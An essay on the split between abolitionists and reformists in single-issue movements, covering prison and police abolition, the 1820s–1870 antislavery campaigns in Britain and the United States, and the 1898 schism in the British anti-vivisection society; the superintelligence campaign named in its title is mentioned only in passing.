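# Abolitionists and reformists inside single-issue movements, from antislavery to the campaign against superintelligence

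## What abolitionists and reformists disagree about

Movements to end a single practice, such as slavery, commercial whaling or experiments on live animals, tend to divide over what outcome to accept. Some members want the practice ended completely and permanently. Others will accept a law that limits it, a halt that may later lapse, or a prohibition with conditions, either because that is all they want or because they expect to ask for more later. This disagreement has troubled campaigns since at least the 1820s and now divides the campaign to stop the development of superintelligence, AI that greatly exceeds human cognitive performance in nearly all domains.

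Each movement has its own words for the two sides and for what they fight over. The meanings below fit all of them.

| Term | Meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Single-issue movement | A movement that organises to change or end one practice, whose members may disagree about everything else | The campaign against commercial whaling |
| Abolitionist | Someone who seeks the total and permanent end of a practice, whether or not the practice is slavery | An organiser who wants a city's police budget cut to zero |
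| Reformist | Someone in the same movement who will accept a partial, regulated or conditional outcome, as the goal or as a step | An organiser who will settle for a ban on police chokeholds |
| Partial measure | A law, treaty or agreement that limits a practice without ending it | A law that ends cash bail and leaves the jails standing |
| Conditional ban | A prohibition that states what must be true before anyone can lift it | A ban on building superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that it can be done safely |
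| Moratorium | A halt that its makers present as temporary, with or without an end date | The halt to commercial whaling that the International Whaling Commission adopted in 1982 |
| Radical flank | The part of a movement whose demands or tactics are more extreme than those of its mainstream | People who want no police at all, in a movement that mostly wants stricter rules for them |
| Schism | A split in which part of an organisation leaves and forms a rival one | Frances Power Cobbe's departure in 1898 from the British anti-vivisection society she had founded, to start another |

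Under these definitions, a person can be both an abolitionist and a reformist by wanting to end a practice entirely and taking partial measures on the way. Much of the argument is about whether such people are patient abolitionists or reformists who call themselves abolitionists.

### Four questions inside one quarrel

Abolitionists and reformists may disagree about the final goal, acceptable intermediate steps, tactics, or allies. People in the American campaign to abolish prisons and police have argued in print about all four, and their disputes show how easily people can agree on one and disagree on another.

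Prison abolitionists disagree even about their goal. The organisers Mariame Kaba and Rachel Herzing hold that prison is never a just response to harm, even for the singer R. Kelly, who is serving a sentence for child sex crimes. In *Reforming Abolition*, Fryer compares their view with that of self-described abolitionists who would keep prison for a "dangerous few", and with the platform of the Movement for Black Lives, which calls for an end to jails and prisons "as we know them". Of these, only Kaba and Herzing are abolitionists in the strict sense. Timing is also unsettled. McLeod (2015), a legal scholar, described abolition as a framework of gradual decarceration, in which other institutions take over the work of criminal law. Fryer reports that by 2021 she had dismissed her own article as "bizarre and disappointing in its guardedness".

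Two people who both want to abolish prisons may disagree about a bill to release everyone serving time for a non-violent offence. One supports it because thousands of people would go home, while the other opposes it because it leaves the rest in prison and implies that they belong there. Barkow (2023) reports in *Promise or Peril?* that American abolitionists have rejected laws of this kind. Many also oppose spending on better conditions or more staff, even where current prisoners would benefit, because they expect the money to entrench imprisonment.

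Abolitionists and reformists who agree on a step may still disagree on tactics. For André Gorz, an Austrian-French theorist of the 1960s New Left, how a movement won a demand mattered as much as the demand itself. *André Gorz and the Path Between Reform and Revolution* (Engler and Engler, 2021) illustrates this with a raise of a dollar an hour. Workers who win the raise in a bitter strike learn what they can do together, which they would not learn if their employer gave it to them as a gift. Two union members who want the same raise can therefore disagree over whether to lobby or strike for it.

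Choosing allies is another difficulty. Some libertarians would abolish public police and prisons because they want a small state, which puts them closer to Kaba on the goal than any liberal reformer is. Fryer still thinks they are dangerous partners, because they would oppose the public programmes that prison abolitionists expect to make prisons unnecessary, and the police might be abolished with nothing to replace them. Gorz considered the opposite case, in which socialists work with social democrats who want the same reform but nothing beyond it. He accepted the alliance as long as the socialists kept the difference in aims clear.

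### The argument against partial measures, and the argument for them

Abolitionists argue first that regulation makes a practice look legitimate. A practice without rules can look like an abuse, but once it has licences, inspectors and a complaints board, it looks like something the state has examined and found tolerable. The public, satisfied that someone has acted, turns to other things. The law that limits the practice also settles which forms of it are lawful, and the people who run it can then point to their compliance.

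Engler and Engler reject the conclusion but concede much of the premise. They accept that supporters often go home after an incremental win and some never come back, that officials take the credit at the signing ceremony, and that organisers whom the state invites to help run a reform stop pressing from outside. The American abolitionist organisation Critical Resistance (2022) adds that some civilian review boards, which oversee the police, come to have a stake in their own continued existence. In *The Abolitionist Stance*, a 2008 talk, the Norwegian sociologist Mathiesen observed that anyone who criticises one part of a prison system is told that the part is necessary to the rest. A critic who accepts this each time ends up refining the system he set out to oppose.

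Reformists answer that people are suffering under the practice today, and that turning down an improvement prolongs their suffering for the sake of a future that may never come. A partial victory also gives a movement members, experience and a reputation for winning, which strengthen its position in the next negotiation. Gorz, though no moderate, stressed this too. He criticised French leftists who feared that any gain for workers would make capitalism more bearable. He thought they behaved as though they already held power, when "the whole question is precisely to get there".

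Barkow also argues that an absolute demand frightens people who would support even drastic cuts in imprisonment but not its abolition, and that politicians then avoid reforms they might otherwise have backed. She thinks this happened with the slogan "Defund the Police". She accepts the abolitionist reply that a more extreme demand can make other reforms look moderate, an effect researchers have tested in other movements.

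Whether to accept reforms depends a great deal on how likely full abolition is, as Barkow says outright. If prisons will stand for another century, refusing to improve them means a century of worse prisons. But if they were ten years from closing, a settlement that made them respectable could do more harm than good. Barkow thinks abolition is a remote prospect, and her evidence is fairly strong. It has made no headway even in the Nordic countries, which start from far more humane prisons.

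The abolitionist argument is harder to assess because it concerns a measure's effects on opinion and institutions years later. It is also unlikely to hold equally for every partial measure. For example, there is little reason to expect buying cameras for the police to have the same effect as closing a jail. Attempts to sort good partial measures from bad ones are based on this idea.

### Reforms that weaken the practice

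Gorz proposed the best-known way of sorting partial measures in *A Strategy for Labor*, published in French in 1964 and in English in 1967. He used the term "non-reformist reform" for a measure meant to weaken a practice and make it easier to end, whereas an ordinary reform would make the practice more acceptable. In his account, a movement chooses such a reform by asking what ought to exist, and not what the present system can accommodate.

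That is vague, but Engler and Engler draw firmer criteria from Gorz's work. The movement must treat the reform as a stage in a longer struggle. It must win the reform by its own action, because reforms made by government decree can be absorbed. And the reform must leave ordinary people with more power than before, which is why Gorz's standard example was workers' control over production. He did not ask for reforms that would destroy capitalism all at once, because workers who could win those would not need intermediate steps.

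The criteria can classify the same measure differently depending on how it is carried out. Gorz's example was a programme to build 500,000 homes. It would be anti-capitalist if the state expropriated the landowners and built the homes as a public service, but would strengthen the system if the state paid private developers to build them. He also accepted that the system could make any reform ineffective if the movement stopped pushing. "The risk must be run," he wrote, "for there is no other way."

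Thomas Mathiesen, who wrote *The Politics of Abolition* in 1974 and co-founded the Norwegian prison-reform association KROM, distinguished reforms differently. A "negative reform" removes a part the system depends on, while a positive reform adds something that gives the system fresh legitimacy. His example of a negative reform is the end of forced labour in Norway. He admits that it probably softened criticism of the penal system and so helped the system a little, but it added nothing that could give the system new legitimacy. He also warns that when the authorities are eager to carry out a negative reform, a positive one is probably hidden behind it.

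Mathiesen's and Gorz's tests can give different results. If a government abolished forced labour without pressure from a movement, Mathiesen could still count part of the system as removed, though he would want to know the government's motives. Gorz would object that the decree left nobody stronger. Workers' control of a factory would pass Gorz's test because it shifts power, but fail Mathiesen's because it adds an institution.

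Norway's experience partly supports both sides of the wider argument. Mathiesen credits the end of forced labour and of the youth prison with a major drop in incarceration, but these partial measures did not lead to the abolition of prisons. In 2008 he conceded that a "no" to prisons "will not occur in our time", though he still defended abolitionism as a stance worth maintaining.

Prison abolitionists in the United States have turned these ideas into checklists. In a chart on policing, Critical Resistance applies four questions to each proposal:

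- Does it reduce funding to the police?
- Does it challenge the notion that police increase safety?
- Does it reduce the tools, tactics and technology that police have?
- Does it reduce the scale of policing?

Critical Resistance objects to body cameras because they cost money, add to surveillance, and support the idea that policing is safe when officers do it properly. It objects to extra training for similar reasons. It also objects to prosecuting officers who kill, a demand many outsiders would consider radical, because a prosecution takes no money or equipment from the police and presents the officer as a bad apple in a sound system. The measures it accepts include a smaller force, a cap on overtime, and an end to paid leave for officers under investigation. It makes a partial exception for review boards, since a board with real power could take weapons and tactics away from the police,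 but it notes that no such board has existed in more than fifty years of organising for one.

Waging Nonviolence (2021) observes that such lists have multiplied because Gorz left room to argue about which demands qualify. Fryer considers the exercise a mistake because it replaces one elusive term with another and leads abolitionists to reject measures that would help people now in prison and might bring them into the movement. An abolitionist writing in the Centre for Crime and Justice Studies' *I would build… radical strategies for resisting the harms of reform* likewise calls the long debate over Mathiesen's categories "in many ways superfluous". Fryer's objection seems right about the hard cases but weaker for the easy ones, and a movement deciding whether to campaign for body cameras could usefully work through the four questions.

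### June 2020: #8CantWait and #8toAbolition

Both kinds of list competed publicly in the weeks after a Minneapolis police officer killed George Floyd. Campaign Zero, an American police-reform group, published #8CantWait, eight rules on the use of force that included bans on chokeholds and on shooting at moving vehicles, and a duty to report every use or threat of force. The group claimed that the eight rules together would cut police killings by 72 percent. Many local officials took up the list.

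Critics were attacking the list on Twitter by 4 June, and abolitionists launched a rival site, #8toAbolition, on 6 June, according to Know Your Meme. Its organisers built it in 24 hours, The American Prospect reported, and two other writers published an open letter criticising the "faulty data science" behind the 72 percent figure. 8 to Abolition called Campaign Zero's list "dangerous and irresponsible". Its organisers wanted a world with no police killings "because there are zero police", and they accused the campaign of misleading a public that had only just begun to consider abolition.

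The two groups had different goals, but 8 to Abolition is also a list of partial measures. The organisers accepted that police and prisons would not vanish overnight, and they endorsed non-reformist reforms by name. They asked cities for the largest police budget cuts they could get each year until the budgets reached zero, and for police to leave schools. They rejected electronic monitoring as an alternative to jail because they considered it another form of control. But they also asked for free communication for prisoners, which improves life inside without closing any prisons. The dispute over steps was therefore about which ones to take, and the measures did not divide as clearly between the two groups as the rhetoric suggested.

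The programme's allies also caused disagreement. Human Rights Watch's *US* (2020) objected on 9 June that the programme let mayors and police chiefs claim to be acting without making the necessary changes. By Mathiesen's rule of thumb, the officials' enthusiasm was a bad sign. The Nation later said the eight rules had worked as a wedge against the demand to defund the police.

Neither side's evidence was decisive. The 72 percent figure rested on contested data. *Defund the Police Actually Means Defunding the Police* sets out the abolitionists' reply, which was that Los Angeles already had five of the eight rules, Chicago six and San Francisco all eight, and all three forces still had serious problems with violence. This is good evidence that the rules were not sufficient, but it doesn't show how many people those forces would have killed without them, which a reformist would want to know.

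The outcome disappointed both camps. Joe Biden, then a presidential candidate, said on 9 June that he opposed defunding the police and preferred to attach conditions to federal aid. Nearly two dozen cities cut or redirected police money, according to The Journalist's Resource, but law enforcement's share of spending across the fifty largest cities rose slightly in 2021. Critical Resistance's *Abolish Policing 2023* (2023) put police killings since 2020 at roughly three a day, close to the thousand a year that 8 to Abolition had cited at the start.

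The historical cases below differ in outcome, period and whether the practice being opposed was a technology. If a pattern appears both in antislavery, which won, and in the campaign against animal experiments, which did not, it is harder to attribute to the peculiarities of one movement.

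## Antislavery in Britain and the United States, 1823 to 1870

Britain outlawed the slave trade in 1807 but not slavery itself. In the early 1820s its colonies still held about 800,000 people as slaves, most of them in the West Indies. Opponents of the trade had expected slavery to die out once ships stopped bringing captives. When it did not, they founded the Society for the Mitigation and Gradual Abolition of Slavery Throughout the British Dominions in 1823. "Mitigation" meant better treatment on the plantations, which would prepare slaves for freedom at some unspecified date. The House of Commons endorsed the idea in resolutions the same year but left most of the work to colonial assemblies, which the planters controlled.

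### Elizabeth Heyrick and the word "gradual"

Elizabeth Heyrick, a manufacturer's daughter from Leicester who had become a Quaker, attacked this programme in an anonymous 1824 pamphlet, *Immediate, Not Gradual Abolition*. She argued that the slave's right to liberty came first and that the planter's losses did not weigh against it. But much of the pamphlet is about tactics. Heyrick argued that planters fought mild proposals as furiously as they would have fought immediate abolition, so abolitionists had gained nothing by reducing their demand. Delay also gave the public time to lose interest. She suspected that slaveholders had invented gradual abolition themselves, knowing that it would breed "a gradual indifference to emancipation itself".

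Gradualists thought that slaves were unready for freedom, that sudden change would end in bloodshed, and that Parliament would refuse immediate emancipation. The men's antislavery society in Leicester, with Heyrick's own brother on its committee, held that "inveterate diseases admit only a slow and gradual cure". Heyrick answered the fear of bloodshed by citing Saint-Domingue, now Haiti, where the veteran campaigner Thomas Clarkson had found no misconduct among some 500,000 freed slaves. That was a generous reading, since the new Haitian state killed most of the remaining French colonists in 1804. Parliament's reluctance worried her less, because she wanted people to stop buying West Indian sugar, which required no Act of Parliament. She claimed that slavery would fall if one person in ten did so, but gave no source for the figure.

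Heyrick's pamphlet seems to have had less influence on British antislavery leaders than was later claimed. The publisher of an 1838 Boston reprint credited it with converting William Wilberforce and the others, but Midgley (1989), in *Women Anti-Slavery Campaigners in Britain, 1787-1868*, found that the national society's journal never mentioned it, although the committee ordered a dozen copies. Joseph Sturge, a Birmingham Quaker who later led the movement's last campaign, recalled that its main early effect was to make Heyrick look like "an amiable eccentric".

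She found her first allies among women. According to Wood's *The Writings of Ladies' Abolitionist Societies in Britain, 1825-1833*, forty-four of them had met at Lucy Townsend's house on 8 April 1825 and founded what became the Female Society for Birmingham. More than seventy women's societies followed. They had no seats on the national committee, and their members could not speak or vote at its annual meetings. In 1827 the Sheffield women's group became the first antislavery society in Britain to call publicly for immediate emancipation, though it would have accepted a "temporary feudal" stage between slavery and wage labour. Women in London and Clifton were more careful and published a denial that they were "urgent for immediate emancipation".

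The women could use their money as leverage. In April 1830 the Birmingham women's society offered the national society £50 on condition that it gave up the word "gradual" and stopped praising the Commons resolutions of 1823, which the women said would "legalize iniquity" if they became law. About seven weeks later the committee removed "mitigation and gradual" from the national society's name.

Historians disagree about how much women influenced the move away from gradualism. David Brion Davis thought Heyrick's pamphlet an isolated call ahead of its time, and Kenneth Corfield concluded that women had little influence on the men's change of mind. Midgley considers that too cautious. Women's societies had supplied over a fifth of the national society's income in 1829, and the change spread from them to provincial men's societies and then to London. The order of events supports her view but,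 as she admits, doesn't show how much of the change was due to the women's pressure and how much to general disappointment with gradualism. Male delegates had also demanded the change at the annual meeting in May.

After changing its name, the society still promoted petitions for a plan to free only children born after a certain date. Sarah Wedgwood, who supported immediate abolition, feared this plan more than mitigation, because she thought "this 3rd thing that looks like emancipation and is not" would satisfy more people. In Edinburgh that October, the minister Andrew Thomson split a public meeting over the same plan. His petition for immediate abolition collected 22,000 signatures, against 1,000 for the gradualist one. Jones (1998), in *The mobilisation of public opinion against the slave trade and slavery*, dates the national society's shift to immediate abolition from a circular it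 had sent out on 1 October, while Midgley dates it to April 1831.

The Agency Committee, which sent paid lecturers around the country to demand immediate abolition, began in June 1831 as a sub-committee of the national society. Its methods came from the provinces, where the Birmingham women had been paying a travelling lecturer since 1829. It later became a separate society, but the two bodies still worked together against the government's bill in 1833, so calling the separation a schism would exaggerate it. The committee's reputation as a breakaway group comes mostly from the memoirs of one of its members, Sir George Stephen, who described a rift between "young England abolitionists" and a timid old guard, but Jones and Midgley both doubt his account.

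### The Act of 1833 and the end of apprenticeship

Thousands of petitions, and pledges that voters extracted from candidates in the 1832 election, pushed the government to act. In May 1833 the colonial secretary, Edward Stanley, proposed a bill that fell far short of immediate abolition. It freed only children under six outright. Older slaves would become "apprentices" and work for their existing masters for another twelve years, and the owners would receive a loan of £15 million. Women collected 187,157 signatures against the plan in ten days.

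Thomas Fowell Buxton, who led the campaign in Parliament, condemned the terms but let the bill proceed, hoping to commit Parliament to some form of abolition and then amend it. One provincial committee censured him. His amendment to cut apprenticeship to one year failed by only seven votes, which persuaded Stanley to offer seven years instead of twelve. The bill's financial terms got worse, as the loan became a gift of £20 million. Buxton tried and failed to have half of it withheld until apprenticeship ended.

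Under the *Slavery Abolition Act 1833* (Irish Statute Book), everyone aged six or over whom the colonies had registered as a slave became an "apprenticed labourer" on 1 August 1834. Apprenticeship was to last until August 1840 for people who worked on the land and until August 1838 for the rest. According to the National Archives' *1833 abolition of slavery act and compensation claims*, apprentices worked without pay and remained tied to their estates, but they could buy their release even if the master objected. The master had to provide food, clothing, lodging and medicine, and could not break up their families.

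The £20 million went to the owners "for the Loss of such Services", in the words of the Irish Statute Book text, and the slaves received nothing. Heyrick had argued in 1824 that any compensation was due to the slave first. She put the planters' demand at £64 million, so they received less than a third of it in cash, plus several years of unpaid labour. Many provincial abolitionists objected to paying the owners at all and found even the Agency society too moderate on this point.

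Apprenticeship soon went wrong. The Act left the detailed rules to colonial legislatures, and Jones describes how they abused this power. In Jamaica, planters withdrew customary food and clothing, the magistrates appointed to protect apprentices often sided with the masters, and overseers continued to flog field workers, including women. Antigua, by contrast, had freed its slaves in 1834 without an apprenticeship.

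The London leaders responded feebly. Buxton raised the matter in the Commons in 1835 but did not force a vote, and a parliamentary inquiry reported in 1836 that the system was working well apart from occasional abuses. The national society then did not meet for a year. Stephen, the self-described young radical of 1831, was no more willing to fight than the older leaders he had mocked.

Sturge therefore ran the campaign from Birmingham. He sailed to the West Indies in November 1836 to collect evidence and brought back James Williams, a Jamaican apprentice. The Birmingham society printed Williams's account of his treatment and distributed it widely. A new committee in the city organised petitions and public meetings. In May 1838 the Commons voted by a majority of three to end apprenticeship at once, and the government reversed the vote within days. By then the planters had their own reasons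 to give way. They would have had to free domestic servants that August while holding field workers for two more years, and they feared that the field workers would stop working. The colonial assemblies ended apprenticeship for everyone on 1 August 1838.

Buxton's compromise looks better in hindsight than it did to his critics, mainly because the Act set an end date for apprenticeship. Sturge's campaign spared field workers two years of forced labour. If the Act had let the colonial assemblies decide how long apprenticeship lasted, Sturge would probably have needed much longer to end it. But Buxton's critics were right that men who had accepted the compromise would be slow to admit it was failing.

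### Immediatism in the United States

American abolitionists first had to defeat a rival plan by the American Colonization Society, founded in 1816, to settle free black Americans in Africa. The plan attracted slaveholders as well as people who disliked slavery but did not want free black neighbours. Black communities in Philadelphia and elsewhere rejected it almost at once. The Boston editor William Lloyd Garrison, a former supporter, attacked it at length in 1832, arguing that it treated black Americans as foreigners and gave slaveholders a respectable reason to wait. According to Essential Civil War Curriculum's *The Abolitionist Movement*, the demand for immediate abolition, known as immediatism, grew out of this fight. Heyrick also had some influence. Midgley notes that an American antislavery paper, *The Genius of Universal Emancipation*, serialised Heyrick's first pamphlet in 1825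 and 1826 and a later one in 1829 and 1830, when Garrison was helping to edit the paper.

Immediatists held that nobody had a right to own another person for one more day, so the work of ending slavery had to begin at once, however long it took. Garrison wrote in 1831 that, no matter how hard he urged immediate abolition, "it will, alas! be gradual abolition in the end". Gradualists, by contrast, accepted that owners could rightfully keep their slaves for the time being.

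New York abolitionists adopted the formula "immediate emancipation, gradually accomplished". It was broad enough for people who expected every slave to go free within the year and for people who expected a long transition with schooling and supervised labour. Both could join the American Anti-Slavery Society, founded in 1833, as long as they rejected colonisation and any right to hold slaves. The formula never worked well as a slogan, because critics noticed only "immediate" and accused the abolitionists of recklessness, while strict immediatists suspected that "gradually" allowed a return to the older programme of gradual abolition.

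### The schism of 1840

The society split seven years later, though not over timetables. Three other quarrels had built up by then.

One dispute among American abolitionists was about women's rights. Angelina and Sarah Grimké, sisters from a slaveholding family in South Carolina, lectured to audiences of men and women in 1837, and ministers in Massachusetts condemned them for it. Garrison defended them. His opponents thought he was adding a second unpopular cause to antislavery.

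Abolitionists also disagreed about elections. Garrison wanted to end slavery by appealing to people's consciences, and he had come to believe that it was a sin to vote under a constitution that protected slavery. Abolitionists in upstate New York wanted candidates of their own, and in the spring of 1840 they nominated James G. Birney, a former slaveholder, for president.

The third quarrel was over ties to the churches. Garrison denounced churches that kept slaveholders as members, and he had begun to question the authority of the clergy in general. Lewis Tappan, an evangelical New York merchant who had paid for much of the society's work, hoped to win the churches over.

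These disputes came to a vote at the annual meeting in New York in May 1840, after the chairman appointed a woman, Abby Kelley, to the business committee. Members doubted the result of a voice vote and insisted on a count. Anne Warren Weston, a Massachusetts abolitionist on Garrison's side, reported about 557 votes for Kelley and 451 against. Her figures add up to 1,008, the same total as in the newspaper report reproduced by The Liberator Files. The published roll of members and delegates listed only 906 people, but it carried a note that it might contain mistakes. Garrison's supporters had travelled from Massachusetts in large numbers, and his opponents thought he had packed the meeting.

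Tappan gave four reasons why he could not sit on a committee with a woman, and another nominee, Amos Phelps, also refused to serve. Some of the hostility was personal. *Breaking Ranks*, a chapter on the Jay family's part in the dispute, quotes a letter in which the young abolitionist John Jay II told his father that Kelley spoke "in a tone of voice resembling a Scream".

The losing side walked out and founded the American and Foreign Anti-Slavery Society under Tappan's leadership. Smith, in *The Liberty Party*, says over 450 people left. Almost exactly that many had voted against Kelley, so Smith may be counting everyone who voted against her as having left. He agrees with Tappan that much more than the woman question was at stake.

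Teach US History's *Historical Background on Antislavery* points out that those who left wanted immediate emancipation, just as Garrison did. They disagreed with him about how to pursue it and whom to recruit, and they believed that Kelley's presence frightened away people who would otherwise have opposed slavery. Without them, the old society moved further from ordinary politics. In 1844 it resolved that every abolitionist had a duty to secede from the United States government.

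### From the Liberty Party to Free Soil

Birney's supporters became the Liberty Party. Most of them accepted that the Constitution gave Congress no power over slavery inside the states, so they asked Congress to act where it did have power, by ending slavery in the capital and the territories and banning the slave trade between states. The party, which also condemned racial discrimination in the North, won few votes.

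| Election | Party and candidate | Votes for president | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1840 | Liberty, James G. Birney | about 7,000 | 0.3% |
| 1844 | Liberty, James G. Birney | about 62,000 | 2.3% |
| 1848 | Free Soil, Martin Van Buren | about 291,000 | 10.1% |
| 1852 | Free Soil, John P. Hale | about 155,000 | 4.9% |

Even a small third-party vote could damage the antislavery cause. In 1844 Birney, the Liberty Party candidate, took nearly 16,000 votes in New York. The Whig Henry Clay lost the state to James K. Polk by about 5,000 votes, and with it the presidency. Clay had wavered on annexing Texas, a slaveholding republic, while Polk was eager to do it. Whigs blamed the Liberty Party for what followed. They were partly right, though not all of Birney's voters would have chosen Clay, who was himself a slaveholder.

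The antislavery vote jumped in 1848 because the new Free Soil Party had a narrower demand and more allies than the Liberty Party. The war with Mexico had raised the question of whether slavery could spread into the conquered land. Most of the Liberty Party joined antislavery Whigs and a faction of New York Democrats in the new party, whose main demand was to keep slavery out of the territories. Its platform left slavery alone in the states and dropped the Liberty Party's call for racial equality. Its candidate, Van Buren, had promised as president to veto any bill to abolish slavery in the capital. Many of its voters simply wanted the West for white farmers. The party's vote fell by almost half in 1852, after most of the New York Democrats returned to their old party.

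Leading Free Soilers such as Salmon Chase believed that slavery would die if it could not expand, which would make their demand to stop its expansion a "non-reformist reform", as André Gorz later used the term. Slaveholders seem to have agreed that the demand threatened slavery. The Republican Party adopted it, Abraham Lincoln won the presidency with it in 1860, and eleven slaveholding states seceded. The war that followed ended slavery within five years. The partial demand did lead to abolition, but in a way that few of its supporters had planned, and the war killed more than 600,000 people.

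Historians disagree about the schism of 1840. Gilbert Barnes, in *The Antislavery Impulse* (1933), treated Garrison as a liability who discredited the cause by tying it to unpopular ones. Aileen Kraditor replied in *Means and Ends in American Abolitionism* (1969) that Garrison had wanted a society open to anyone who opposed slavery, whatever they thought about women or voting, and that his opponents had tried to narrow it. The split left abolitionism without a single organisation that could speak for it, as the University of Texas at Austin's *Divisions within the Anti-Slavery Movement* observes. It does not seem to have crippled the electoral wing, whose vote grew about ninefold between 1840 and 1844. But the fight over Texas accounts for some of that growth, and nobody can say how an undivided society would have fared.

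### The dispute of 1865

By the spring of 1865 Congress had passed the Thirteenth Amendment to abolish slavery, and the states were close to ratifying it. Members of the American Anti-Slavery Society disagreed about whether their work was over. According to the notice for the May meeting, reprinted in The Liberator Files' *Annual Meeting of the American Anti-Slavery Society*, some members wanted to dissolve the society at once, others wanted to wait for ratification, and a third group wanted to continue until black Americans had full civil rights.

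Garrison wanted to dissolve the antislavery society. His friend Henry Clarke Wright told him in a letter of 15 March 1865 it was fitting that "as Slavery dies" the society should die with it. Wendell Phillips, the Boston orator and Garrison's closest ally for decades, answered that freedom without the vote would not last. The two sides disagreed over whether an antislavery society was the right body to campaign for equal rights. Garrison's side did not reject black suffrage. In a letter of 3 May 1865, Oliver Johnson urged Garrison to raise the issue himself to gain the upper hand over Phillips, and to present dissolution as a change of duties rather than a neglect of them.

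Garrison and Phillips also disagreed about what the society had set out to abolish. Garrison thought it was the legal ownership of people, which the Thirteenth Amendment ended. Phillips thought slavery would survive in other forms as long as former masters kept political control over former slaves. Sturge had met the same difficulty in 1835, when British law had abolished slavery but the floggings continued. Charles Lenox Remond, a black abolitionist who had lectured for the society since the 1830s, sided with Phillips. Garrison dismissed his speech as "querulous, fault-finding".

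The members voted 118 to 48 to continue the society. They still wanted Garrison as president, and his nomination met with "tumultuous applause", according to The Liberator Files' *Continued record of AASS meeting*. He declined, and they elected Phillips. Johnson gave up the editorship of the society's newspaper. In January 1866 Garrison tried to disband the Massachusetts society and lost again, according to Osborne's *In Boston, the Massachusetts Anti-Slavery Society rejects a proposal to disband*.

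Events soon supported Phillips. Within months of the May meeting, southern legislatures began to pass "black codes" that restricted where freed people could work and punished them for leaving an employer. By then his society was "much depleted" after Garrison's supporters retired, according to a biographical entry by the historian James Brewer Stewart, quoted by House Divided. Phillips kept it going for five more years and closed it in 1870, once the states had ratified the Fifteenth Amendment, which forbade them to deny anyone the vote because of race. By the early 1900s the southern states had found other ways to keep most black men from voting.

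## The British campaign against animal experiments and its split of 1898

Frances Power Cobbe, an Irish writer and social reformer, led the British campaign against vivisection, the Victorian word for experiments on live animals. She compared her side with the early opponents of slavery, and like many of them she began by asking for less than abolition. The controversy broke out in 1874. According to the Darwin Correspondence Project's *Darwin and vivisection*, the Royal Society for the Prevention of Cruelty to Animals unsuccessfully prosecuted a French physiologist for experimenting on dogs at a medical congress in Norwich. At the end of 1875 Cobbe founded her own society, usually called the Victoria Street Society after its London address.

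In her memoir, Cobbe recalls hearing from all sides that Parliament would never pass a total ban. The society therefore promoted a bill of restrictions, which she hoped would prevent torture and "anything at all approaching thereto". She still saw cruelty as an abuse that good rules could remove from animal experiments. Doctors did not think they needed such rules. Bates (2017) notes in *The Research Defence Society* that a petition with 3,000 medical signatures led the Home Secretary, Richard Cross, to weaken the bill.

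### The Act of 1876

The Cruelty to Animals Act 1876 allowed only licence holders to experiment on live animals, and it made the Home Secretary answerable to Parliament for the system. Lecturers had to anaesthetise any animal they used in a demonstration. Researchers normally had to use anaesthetics too, but they could get a certificate excusing them if anaesthesia would defeat the purpose of the experiment. The Act did not limit the number of experiments.

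Cobbe sent furious letters to her friends in Parliament. Lord Shaftesbury, the society's president and a veteran of the campaigns for factory laws, answered her on 16 August 1876. He explained that Cross had offered this bill or none, and that a law, "however imperfect", would condemn the practice, limit it and give campaigners something to amend later. He doubted that another Home Secretary would ever challenge the scientists. He did not trust the public either, whose sympathy had been "only noisy" and had produced few signatures and little money. But he told Cobbe that she was justified in campaigning for total abolition and that he sympathised with her. He evidently saw no contradiction between accepting the Act and wanting to end vivisection.

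The physiologists soon adapted to the Act. Bates quotes an 1882 letter in which one of their supporters expected "effectual pressure upon officials" to keep its administration harmless. An association of medical researchers advised the Home Office on whom to license, so the people the Act regulated helped to administer it.

Cobbe's society itself tried to enforce the law in 1881 by prosecuting the physiologist David Ferrier. Two medical journals had described his operations on monkeys, and he had no licence. In court, a reporter for one of the journals said that Ferrier's colleague Gerald Yeo had operated, and the case collapsed. Three years later Ferrier and Yeo published the experiments as joint work.

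### Why Cobbe turned to abolition

Cobbe had given up on restriction long before then. In the autumn of 1876 she told the committee that she would stay as honorary secretary only if the society adopted total prohibition as its principle. That November, members voted to watch over the Act and work to extend it into a ban on painful experiments, and in August 1878 the society publicly committed itself to total prohibition. Three committee members retired on good terms, and the Archbishop of York resigned as vice-president.

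The failed compromise was only part of her reasoning. She had come to believe that the state could permit or forbid vivisection as a method of research but could not make it humane, because rules about suffering had nothing to do with what the researcher was trying to find out. She also argued that as long as any vivisection was legal, students would go on acquiring what she called the "Vice of Scientific Cruelty", and she considered this moral damage a stronger reason for prohibition than the animals' pain.

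For similar reasons she disliked an argument her allies favoured, that vivisection had produced no useful medicine. She agreed that it had produced almost nothing. But campaigners who relied on the argument seemed to admit that one important discovery would justify the practice.

Cobbe eventually decided that the defeat of 1876 might have been providential. She wrote that if the original bill had passed, the society would have dissolved at once and the law might have gone unenforced. This is a serious argument against partial victories, although the society could have stayed to monitor the law, as it resolved to do with the weaker one that passed.

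### The vote of February 1898

Abolition made no progress in Parliament. The Commons rejected a bill for total prohibition by 222 votes to 83 in 1877, and the Lords rejected another by 97 to 16 in 1879. Opponents talked out a third in 1883, and the society got no further debate in either House before the split.

In April 1897 Stephen Coleridge, a barrister, became honorary secretary of the society, which around this time renamed itself the National Anti-Vivisection Society. He proposed a bill for "lesser measures" to put checks on licensed experimenters, though he had not yet settled what they would be. In the mid-1880s he and his brother had urged Cobbe to support restriction, and she had replied with a pamphlet, *The Fallacy of Restriction*. Cobbe admits that his position had changed since then, and he now presented the lesser measures as steps towards prohibition and no longer as a final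 settlement.

The resolution before the society's council likewise would keep total abolition as "the ultimate object" but let the society seek laws in the meantime that saved animals from "scientific torture", according to the text in Bates. Coleridge's argument was much the same as Shaftesbury's in 1876, and twenty years of failed bills had strengthened it. Coleridge dedicated his 1916 book, *Vivisection*, to Shaftesbury's memory.

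Cobbe shared Coleridge's goal but objected to pursuing it in steps. She thought he overrated Parliament and underrated popular propaganda. She believed propaganda would decide the matter in the end, and that a campaign for half measures would paralyse it. A speaker who calls vivisection an abominable sin at one meeting cannot easily ask for more inspectors at the next. She had also accepted a compromise before and felt cheated by it. Coleridge could have replied that in twenty years her propaganda hadn't won even a second reading, the Commons vote on a bill's principle.

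Some of the quarrel was personal. Cobbe had lived in Wales since 1884, and she suspected that newer members found her many letters a nuisance. Lady Camperdown, who had worked with Cobbe since 1874, wrote from her deathbed to beg the chairman not to support the lesser measures, but nobody read the letter to the meeting. On 9 February 1898 the council adopted Coleridge's policy by 29 votes to 23.

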